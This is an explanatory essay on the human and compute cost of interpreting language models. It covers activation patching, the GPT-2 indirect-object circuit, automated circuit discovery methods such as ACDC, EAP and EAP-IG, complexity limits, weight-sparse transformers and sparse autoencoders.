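# The cost of interpreting AI models: manual work, expensive search, and methods that generalise to new questions

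## What it takes to answer one question about a model's internals

Interpretability research tries to explain what an AI model does using the numbers inside it as well as the text it produces. These numbers come from training, and anyone who runs the model can record them all, but they have no labels. A researcher who wants to know why a language model gave a certain answer, or whether it has encoded a certain fact, has to work out which numbers matter and what they represent. With most methods, much of that work has to be repeated for each new question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists researcher time, experimental complexity, slower iteration and computing power among the demands of such analysis.

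### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in one of Meta's Llama models (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation.

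Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and it consists of several attention heads that work side by side, each with its own learned rule for which earlier tokens to draw on. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the list for each token separately. Both parts add their output to what was already there. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write a layer as

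h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the state after attention has made its addition. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can split the final state into the contributions of single heads and MLPs. After the last layer the model converts the state into one score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and the logits into probabilities for the next token.

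Single neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, are poor units of explanation because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in activations, often directions, that stand for a concept. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat" while 1 and 3 mean "chair", so a few neurons can represent many concepts. Barez and colleagues require that a feature predict when its concept is present and that changing the feature change the behaviour associated with that concept.

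A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that produces a given behaviour. Even a small model has many components and connections to choose from. GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each, and *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts roughly 32,000 connections between the model's components.

### Activation patching

An activation can contain information that the model doesn't use. Activation patching is the standard way to test whether the model uses it. Lincroft and colleagues explain the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs the second prompt unchanged. A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation, at one layer and one token, with the saved activation from the Eiffel Tower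 run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. If it stays at "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere. Repeating the test at every layer and token shows where the model carries the difference.

The sweep takes only computing time, but the researcher has to choose the pair of prompts carefully, because patching can only find parts of the model that deal with whatever differs between them. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) pair the Colosseum prompt with different prompts. Pairing it with an Italian translation locates where the model represents the language of the sentence. Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates where the model represents the landmark, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates where it represents the choice of which fact to recall.

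The result of a patching experiment also depends on the direction of copying. Copying activations from a working prompt into a broken one shows which components are enough to restore a behaviour, while copying the other way shows which ones the behaviour needs. Suppose an output requires both component A and component B. Restoring only one has no effect, so the first kind of experiment misses both, but breaking either one has a visible effect. If either component is enough alone, restoring one has a visible effect and breaking only one does not. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of score and the way the prompt is corrupted could also change the results. Findings may not hold for prompts outside the experiment.

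### One investigation done by hand

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small, is the best-known example of the whole process. The circuit it found is familiar enough that GPT-5 can describe it on request, as a transcript in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence. The task is called indirect object identification.

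Choosing this behaviour took judgement but hardly any computation. The team wanted something linguistically meaningful that a simple procedure could solve: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one left. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which reuses the task, notes that it is also practical because the right answer is a single token, success is easy to score, and the sentence can be varied in controlled ways. Many questions people would like to ask about a model, such as whether it suspects it is being tested, have none of these properties.

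The team then wrote 15 sentence templates for the prompts and filled them with random names, places and objects. They also built a matched set with three unrelated names in each sentence, so that no name repeats and there is no right answer. To switch a component off, they replaced its activations with averages from this matched set. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the signal that a name repeats, because a name repeats in every one of them. The team also had to average within each template, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. A script can generate any number of such sentences, but someone who understands the task has to notice these problems.

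The study's metric was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The model gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%, but the metric deliberately isolates the choice between the two names and leaves aside why the model expects a name there at all. Choosing the metric meant deciding what the study would explain, but calculating it took almost no computation.

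The team then searched backwards from the output using path patching, a refinement that changes what one head sends to a chosen later component while leaving its other routes alone. A first sweep over all the heads found three whose replacement sharply lowered the logit difference and two whose replacement raised it. To find out what influenced the first three, the researchers had to choose which of a head's three kinds of input to trace. They argued that the input controlling where the head attends was the most promising, swept again, and found four earlier heads. A further sweep traced the inputs to those four. The sweeps were automated, but the researchers had to decide what each one should target.

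Working out what each head does took the most human effort of all, because every group needed its own experiment:

- The first three heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name, which suggested that they copy whatever they look at. A test on their weights supported this. The name they would be reading appeared among their top five outputs more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The team called them name movers.
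- The four earlier heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The researchers built a series of altered data sets to find out whether these heads pass on the name itself or its position, and found that both matter, position more.
- For the heads that detect the repetition, the team used strings of random tokens, to see whether the heads still looked back to an earlier copy of the same token.

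When the researchers disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They added eight of these backup heads to their account, and the final version has 26 heads in seven classes.

Checking the result again took both manual work and computation. With everything outside the circuit switched off, the model kept 87% of its original logit difference. The researchers also required the circuit and the full model to degrade similarly when they removed the same heads from both. They could not try every subset of heads, because the number of subsets grows exponentially. Removing random subsets and whole classes of heads gave reassuring results, but the explanation failed the hardest test, a search for the worst case, which found subsets where the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, most of the original 3.56. The researchers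 left out further checks on two of the classes for lack of time. They also did not study the MLPs, although the model cannot do the task when all of them after the first layer are disabled. The explanation did lead to a correct prediction. If the model works by spotting a duplicate name, then repeating the other name as well should confuse it, and sentences of that kind raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%.

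Very little of this work transfers to a new question. GPT-2 small also completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, and Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how another group investigated that. The sentence contains no names, so the group needed new prompts, a new neutral set and a new metric, the probability of later years minus that of earlier ones. Much of the mechanism lay in late MLPs, which the study of names had set aside. Researchers do reuse techniques and a vocabulary of head types, but the vocabulary can mislead. A type of head already known for continuing repeated sequences had a different function in the names circuit. A circuit also doesn't simply carry over to a bigger model. When Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, some of the heads that drove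 its output did not attend to the two names.

### Which steps remain manual

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, breaks this kind of work into five steps: define a task, divide the network into parts, find the relevant parts, describe what each part does while testing the description, and validate the whole. Automated circuit discovery algorithms can now carry out the third step, and language models can draft descriptions of individual features, but people still define the task. In the fourth step, researchers work over several rounds, relying on intuition and custom experiments, though papers usually report only the final description. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues conclude that automating the entire pipeline as it stood would still produce unsatisfactory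 explanations.

The review also warns of what it calls "streetlight interpretability". Researchers have picked tasks that are simple to define and study, so published results make the work look easier than it would be for an arbitrary question. On this view, the weeks or months spent finding a famous circuit are closer to a lower bound than to the typical time needed. A circuit can also fit a set of prompts well on average but fit individual prompts badly, which is a problem if the question is about one particular answer that a model gave.

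Better tools have reduced the search, but people still have to do part of the work. When Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku with largely automatic methods, understanding the result still took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Lincroft and colleagues gave thirteen philosophy graduate students a ready-made notebook for reading a model's intermediate states as words. Nine of the ten who finished found potentially interesting behaviour on prompts of their own, but participants struggled to design experiments that could support a general claim, and one produced more graphs than they could look at. The workshop was small and the students were novices, but it suggests that human effort is the bottleneck, as the expert accounts do.

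### A formula for the cost

It helps to separate three kinds of expense:

total = F + Q·c + T·r

F is the fixed cost of each model, incurred once. Q is the number of queries, or questions about the model's internals, and c is the cost of each query, including the working hours of whoever designs and checks it. T is the total number of activations read, and r is the cost of reading one. In the study of names, F was close to zero because GPT-2 small is free to download, and almost all of the cost came from c.

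In an example with invented methods and prices, method A needs no preparation, but each question costs $1,000 to set up, and reading an activation then costs $0.0001. Method B costs $50,000 to train, after which each question costs $1 and reading an activation costs $0.01.

| Invented case | Q | T | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few questions about a little text | 10 | 10,000 | 10,001 | 50,110 |
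| Many questions about a moderate amount | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 61,000 |
| A few questions about a great deal of text | 10 | 100,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,050,010 |

If T is small enough to ignore, B starts to use fewer total resources than A at the 51st question. In general, B uses fewer when Q·(c_A − c_B) is larger than F_B + T·(r_B − r_A), meaning that the savings across all questions exceed the resources used for training and any extra reading. Using a large amount of resources once so that each later query needs little is called amortisation.

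B can lose its advantage in two ways. A new model may require a new F, and if a person has to check each of B's answers by hand, c must include that work. If each check adds 900 to c, for example, B breaks even only at the 506th question.

Training a program once to find circuits does not guarantee that each later question will take little compute. Khadka trained a single program to find circuits for twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small, and it also recovered known circuits for behaviours outside its training set. But it used more compute than a fresh search for each behaviour and found larger circuits. Unless each new question takes less compute than a fresh search, answering more questions cannot make up for the compute spent on training.

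Meanwhile, demand for answers is rising. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a shift towards immediate safety uses, including investigations of misbehaviour, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Each incident brings its own questions, so Q grows with the number of incidents.

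### Three meanings of "few examples"

Claims that a method generalises from few examples can refer to three quite different savings.

A method may accept a question in plain words, without any examples. *Scalable end-to-end interpretability*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, proposes training an AI assistant on a large amount of data about a model and then letting people ask it questions. Each new question then takes about as much work as typing it and checking the answer.

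A method may instead take a few examples in the prompt, such as four activations with the concept and four without. This requires no retraining, but someone has to find the eight examples and make sure the two groups differ in the intended way.

Some methods, such as probes, need a small training set for every question. A probe is a small classifier that detects one property in a model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues point out that defining a data set for a single concept may take a lot of human effort, and that a probe can only find concepts that someone has already defined precisely enough to label.

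The usual jargon makes these differences hard to see. Khadka calls the transfer to unseen behaviours "zero-shot", meaning that the program got no further training, but each behaviour still came with twenty matched pairs of prompts.

### Five proposals

Researchers have proposed five main ways to bring the cost down:

- Cheaper search leaves the question and the prompts to a person and hands the hunt for the circuit to an algorithm, which lowers c.
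- Reusable feature labels depend on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list, so that researchers can label the list once and consult it for every later question.
- AI agents as investigators are language models with access to research tools, which plan and run the experiments that would otherwise take up a researcher's hours.
- Learning from labelled examples means training a probe for each concept, with a moderate c and a very low r.
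- Trained readers are language models that take activations as input and answer questions about them in words, at the price of a large F.

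## Making the search for circuits cheaper

More efficient search still uses activation patching to test explanations, but requires fewer patching experiments. The case for this approach is strong. A patching experiment changes the model and records what happens, so its result does not depend on whether a second trained network describes activations accurately. The method needs no training, which keeps F close to zero, and researchers can apply it to a new model as soon as they have the weights. Fast approximations make mistakes, but researchers can catch many of them by running the exact experiment on the few components the approximation selects.

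### Removing connections one at a time

Conmy and colleagues automated the patching sweeps with an algorithm called ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. A person first supplies prompts that produce the behaviour, matching corrupted prompts that do not, and a threshold τ. The person also chooses the graph, which lists the model's components as nodes and has an edge wherever the output of one feeds into another. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so a head in layer 2 has an edge to every component in every later layer. The algorithm then takes these steps:

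1. It runs the model on the corrupted prompts and stores the activations.
2. It starts from the full graph and sorts the nodes from the output back to the input.
3. At each node it takes the incoming edges one by one. It replaces what the edge carries with the stored activation and runs the model again, leaving every edge it has already removed in its corrupted state.
4. It measures how far the output has moved from that of the full model, using the KL divergence, a distance between two probability distributions that is zero when they match. If cutting the edge adds less than τ to the divergence, the edge stays out for good. Otherwise the algorithm puts it back.
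5. After the last node, it returns the edges that remain.

In symbols, ACDC removes an edge when

D_KL(G‖H_new) − D_KL(G‖H) < τ

where G is the full model, H is the graph so far and H_new is H without the edge. A larger τ gives a smaller circuit. The result is a wiring diagram with no labels on it.

The order in which ACDC tests edges can affect the result, because each removal changes the conditions for the next test. Suppose either of two edges is enough to produce a behaviour. Removing the one tested first has no effect, so ACDC drops it. The other is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. The final circuit works, but it doesn't show that either edge would have been enough, and testing them in the reverse order would have kept the other edge.

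ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges on the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and the set included all five types of component in their circuit. Conmy and colleagues compared methods more systematically using the area under a ROC curve, which is roughly the chance that a method ranks an edge from the published circuit above an edge from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. ACDC scored 0.869 on indirect object identification, 0.853 on the years task and 0.982 on completing Python documentation. Subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, scored 0.823, 0.806 and 0.937 on the same tasks.

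These results depended heavily on human choices. When the team replaced the KL divergence with the metric from each original study, the documentation score hardly changed, but indirect object identification fell to 0.589 and the years task to 0.461, which is worse than guessing. On a toy transformer built to reverse a list, ACDC scored 0.200 with corrupted activations and a perfect 1.000 with zeros instead. It also tended to miss heads that make the right answer less likely. The published circuits are an imperfect standard too, since the people who found them by hand reported gaps in their understanding. In *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a set of course notes, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) argue that the algorithm matters less than the idea that a program can do this search and that known circuits can be used to test how well it does.

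ACDC runs the model once for each edge and each prompt. Llama-3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP. A model of that shape has 32 × 33 = 1,056 nodes, and at most 1,056 × 1,055 / 2 = 557,040 pairs of nodes. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot feed one another, which rules out 15,872 pairs. The remaining 541,168 pairs are edges, and testing them all on 100 prompts takes about 54 million runs.

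Other ways of drawing the graph give larger numbers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, counting the three kinds of input to each head separately. Counted the same way, the larger model has about 1.6 million edges. If each node is a single neuron at a single token position, the nodes alone number 2.7 billion for Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, according to *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024).

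### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching replaces these separate runs with a single calculation. Let a be an activation in the original run, a′ the same activation in the corrupted run, and L the metric. Exact patching puts a′ into the original run and measures L(a′) − L(a). A Taylor expansion writes the patched value as

L(a′) = L(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇L(a) + terms in higher powers of (a′ − a)

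The gradient ∇L(a) records how fast the metric changes as each number in the activation changes slightly. Dropping the higher terms leaves the estimate

L(a′) − L(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇L(a)

As an invented example, suppose an activation of two numbers is (2, 1), its value in the corrupted run is (3, −1), and the gradient is (0.5, 0.2). The difference is (1, −2), so the estimated effect is 1 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.1.

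This method needs few passes because most of the calculation is shared across components. A forward pass on the original prompt produces every a, and a forward pass on the corrupted prompt produces every a′. One backward pass, the calculation also used in training, then produces the gradient for every activation in the model. Three passes are therefore enough to score every component. They are also enough to score every edge, since the estimate for an edge is the change in the sender's output multiplied by the gradient at the receiver's input. For 100 pairs of prompts, the 32-layer model needs 300 passes, compared with 54 million for testing each pair of components.

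Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned this into a search method called edge attribution patching, or EAP, which scores every edge and keeps the top k. It recovered the known circuit better than ACDC on two of three tasks. (They describe the number of runs that ACDC needs as growing exponentially with the number of nodes. With one test per edge, it grows at most with the square.)

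Attribution scores were surprisingly poor estimates of the effects that exact patching measures. In a small model that completes documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and made effects look about twice as large as they were. A search method can still work with such scores because it only has to rank the important edges near the top. Syed and colleagues also found that running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone. EAP can thus reduce the number of edges that ACDC, which needs more compute, has to test.

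### Where the estimate fails

A gradient describes how the metric changes near the original activation, but patching can move the activation far away. The estimate is inaccurate when the metric curves or levels off between the original and patched activations.

In the extreme case, the gradient is exactly zero. This happens when the metric is the KL divergence from the original output, because the divergence is at its minimum on the original run. Every component then gets a score of zero. This is a problem because KL divergence worked best for ACDC on most tasks.

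Attention causes a more common version of the problem. A head turns raw scores into weights that add up to one. When one token already has nearly all the weight, small changes to its score have almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero. Attribution patching then estimates a small effect for a component that may matter a great deal, because a large change could still move the head's attention to another token.

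A component's effects can also cancel, as when it raises the metric through its direct connection to the output and lowers it by a similar amount through later layers. Its true overall effect is then a small difference between two large numbers, and a slight error in estimating either one can make the total appear close to zero.

Kramár and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, designed a variant called AtP\* to repair the errors from attention and cancellation. For attention, it recalculates the head's weights exactly with the corrupted input and uses the gradient only for the computation after that. Doing this for all heads takes less compute than two extra forward passes. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer so that the layer can't cancel the direct effect, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. The 32-layer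 model would need 32 more backward passes for each pair of prompts, which is still far less compute than an exhaustive sweep.

The researchers recommend going down the ranked list afterwards and patching the top components exactly. This exposes components that the estimate overrated, but misses important ones far down the list. To limit that risk, they patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate an upper bound on the size of any effect they missed. In tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters, both AtP\* and plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the other approximations they tried. Most of these tests used single pairs of prompts, because checking the right answer exhaustively takes so much compute.

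Hanna and colleagues repaired flat gradients with integrated gradients, a technique that researchers had previously used to find which input words matter. They blend the original and corrupted prompts in several proportions, calculate the gradient at each blend and average the results:

score = (a′ − a) · (1/m) Σ ∇L(at blend k), for k = 1 to m

EAP-IG measures the metric's slope at several blends of the two prompts. If the metric changes anywhere between the prompts, the slope should be nonzero at some of the blends. Five blends were enough, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much compute as EAP. It also works with the KL divergence, because the blends lie away from the minimum, where the slope is zero.

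They judged circuits by faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when every edge outside the circuit carries corrupted activations. EAP's circuits for subject-verb agreement failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored one essential edge, from the input to the first MLP, too low. EAP-IG avoided this problem. But on indirect object identification, with the logit difference as the metric, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching soon passed 0.8.

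Their results also cast doubt on scoring a search by how much of a known circuit it recovers, because a circuit that matches most of the known one can still fail if a few edges are missing. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" leads to "gems") share 58% of the nodes that appear in either. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task.

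### Accuracy and speed

In *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. (A separate track tests methods for finding where a model stores one concept.) For each method, they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and measured the gap between the circuit's behaviour and the model's. In the table below, 0 means the circuit matched the model perfectly at every size, and a dash means the method needed too much compute to run.

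| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Names, Llama-3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |

EAP-IG was the best method on average. Exact patching did badly on Qwen, perhaps because it was so slow that the researchers gave it fewer examples. It also tests each edge alone, which doesn't reliably predict what happens when thousands are removed together. Attribution methods share that weakness. The science questions were harder for every method that could handle them. But a gap of 0.01 on an 8-billion-parameter model is good evidence that a search that takes little compute can work on models much larger than GPT-2 small when the task is clean.

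Entrants to a later competition on the same benchmark did well by combining several methods and discarding components whose effects were unstable, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) removes nodes of several sizes, from whole layers down to neurons, in one optimisation. The method used between a third and an eleventh of the memory that edge pruning needs, so an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fitted on a single 40 GB graphics card.

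*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) combines a fast search with a slow one. Edge attribution patching (EAP) removes the edges that look least important, and edge pruning then learns which of the rest to keep. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, EAP alone took 4 seconds and reached an accuracy of 0.698 against the circuit found by hand. Edge pruning alone took 2,921 seconds and reached 0.772. The hybrid took 1,579 seconds, 46% less than edge pruning, and reached 0.759. Its accuracy was six percentage points higher than EAP's, but it took almost 400 times as long.

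The hybrid kept important heads that EAP had dropped at the same circuit size. These heads steer the model away from the repeated name, but EAP dropped them because each has a small effect by itself. Gu and colleagues tested only this task on this model, so it's unclear how much time the hybrid would save elsewhere.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method that finds circuits without interventions. It records activations while the model runs normally, then uses regression to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components. The regression penalises every connection it uses, so most weak connections are set to zero. CircuitLasso usually returns one circuit for a whole set of prompts, whereas an attribution graph traces a single prompt.

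Across 17 test cases, mostly small artificial transformers with known circuits, CircuitLasso was about three times as fast as EAP-IG, with similar accuracy. It took 16.3 seconds per case on average, against 49.1 for EAP-IG and 33.7 for EAP. Its circuits differed from the correct ones by an average of 3.16 edges, compared with 2.98 and 3.61. However, its regression finds components that vary together, which may not affect each other. In GPT-2 small, one of its circuits linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to a feature for hunger and thirst, probably because the two often occurred in the same sentences. A patching experiment could test such a link, so CircuitLasso may be more useful for suggesting circuits than for confirming them.

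*CircuitKIT* (2026) packages ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and several other methods together, so researchers can find a circuit with one and check it against another.

### What complexity theory rules out

None of these methods guarantees that its circuit is the smallest one that works. With 541,168 possible edges, there are 2^541,168 possible circuits, which is too many to check, but an algorithm might find the smallest without checking them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham examined this possibility in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). They turned common questions about circuits into precise mathematical problems and classified how hard each is for multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler networks than transformers.

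Many of the problems are intractable. One is to find a circuit of at most a given size that produces the network's answer on a single input. Others are to find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the answer, or whose patching transfers the answer from another input. These problems are NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Many remain hard even when a feature such as the network's depth or the circuit's size is small, and many are also hard to approximate efficiently.

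More modest questions can be easy to answer. Suppose a researcher wants a circuit that gives the right answer on one input and contains at least one neuron whose removal would make it fail. The researcher can remove neurons one at a time and run the network after each removal. The whole network gives the right answer and the empty network does not, so the network must fail after some removal. The circuit just before that removal meets both conditions. This takes at most one run per neuron, but the circuit may also contain many neurons it doesn't need.

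The hardness results mean that a fast search cannot guarantee a minimal circuit, even with a good algorithm or faster hardware. ACDC considers edges in one fixed order, and EAP scores them separately, so either can miss a smaller circuit that a full search would find.

A worst-case proof needs only some difficult networks, so the results don't show that circuits in trained language models are hard to find. Such proofs usually construct the difficult networks by building a known hard problem into the weights, and training on ordinary text may never produce anything like that. The same kind of theoretical limit applies to programs that solve logic problems, yet they handle many large industrial cases. The small gaps in the benchmark suggest that faithful circuits can be found for some simple tasks, though they don't show that those circuits are the smallest. An alternative is to prove properties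 of the particular circuit that a search returns, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to do.

### Training models to have small circuits

Changing the model can also shrink the search. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

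The team trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well enough. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

Some circuits are small enough to describe in full. The circuit that closes a Python string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, with nodes as small as single neurons and channels. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies its type from the second. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long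 list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The model made this mistake, and long lists also caused it in ordinary models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. They had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. The extra computing greatly increases F in the cost formula, and the model it makes easier to understand is one that few people would choose to use.

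Gao and colleagues see two ways around this. One is to study sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3 and look for the same patterns in stronger models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with translators between their activations at each layer. In early tests, changing one quotation-mark channel in the sparse model and translating the change made the ordinary model much more likely to use the other kind of quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on Python punctuation. The researchers suggest building such paired models for narrow but important behaviours such as deception, which would take fewer resources than explaining everything a frontier model does.

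Two follow-up papers extended the idea. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) starts from an existing model and alternates between removing edges and retraining what is left, until one behaviour depends on very few edges. In the cases where this produced circuits of 16 edges or fewer, accuracy was 0.965, compared with 0.026 after cutting to the same size in one step. However, retraining changes the model, so a condensed circuit may not show how the original model produced the behaviour.

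### What people still do by hand

For every method in this section, someone must first write the prompts, and, as in patching by hand, the contrast between them limits what the search can find. If the prompts differ in a way the researcher didn't intend, the algorithm can return a circuit for that difference instead. The researcher must also choose the metric, how finely to divide the model and how large a circuit to accept.

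*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that explaining what a circuit's components do still largely requires human analysis. Published timings don't always include this work. For example, Yin and colleagues used their method to stop a classifier from relying on gender when predicting a person's profession. The computation took 107 seconds on a 9-billion-parameter model, compared with 908 seconds for an older method based on patching. Both figures exclude the time a person spent deciding which features represented gender.

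Even the sparse models still required manual work. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. They spent part of that time deleting nodes that the automatic search should have removed, and part running patching experiments to check their descriptions. At that rate, 1,000 questions would take 1,000 working days, even if the search itself took no time.

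## Labelling a model's features once and reusing the labels

Researchers could explain a model's parts before anyone asks a question, instead of starting again with each new circuit. A team could split a model's activations into features, label every feature and publish the list. Anyone with a question about the model could then check which features were active and read their labels. In the cost formula, this lowers c, the cost of each query, and raises F, the fixed cost.

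A labelled list can also help a researcher notice a concept in a single transcript that they weren't looking for. In a circuit search, the researcher must already suspect something in order to write the contrasting prompts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe a typical investigation using features, in which researchers find transcripts where a model behaves worryingly and look for important features that were active in them, such as distress or awareness of being tested. They can then use those features to monitor other transcripts.

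Publishing a list also spreads its cost over many users. Neuronpedia, a public library of features, hosts lists for models from Google, Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and others. A student can use these lists without paying to train anything.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Most of these lists come from sparse autoencoders, or SAEs. An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

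f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or on to some degree. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n)

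The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and is weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild activations accurately by using thousands of meaningless features at once. If λ is too large, the SAE loses information because too few features are active.

In an invented example, the activation is (2, 1) and λ is 0.1. The SAE could reconstruct the activation perfectly by combining the direction (1, 0) at strength 2 with the direction (0, 1) at strength 1, for a penalty of 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.30. A single feature with the direction (0.89, 0.45) and a strength of 2.24 rebuilds the same activation with a penalty of 0.22. If this pattern is common in the model's activations, training favours giving it its own feature. All directions must have the same length, because the SAE could otherwise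 reduce the penalty by making directions longer and strengths smaller.

Penalising total strength makes the SAE underestimate how strong its features are. Google DeepMind uses a design called JumpReLU, which instead penalises the number of active features and gives each feature a threshold below which it stays off.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. By 2024 Anthropic had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with lists of up to 34 million features. The team set out two assumptions behind the method in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread: that models represent concepts as directions, and that a model fits in more concepts than its activations have dimensions by letting those directions overlap (the superposition hypothesis).

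Training SAEs for a whole model takes a lot of computing and storage because each layer needs its own SAE. Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope, released in 2024, has more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Training them took more than 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. In Gemma 2 9B, a layer's activation for one token is 3,584 numbers, or about 7 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so a billion tokens produce about 7 terabytes for a single layer.

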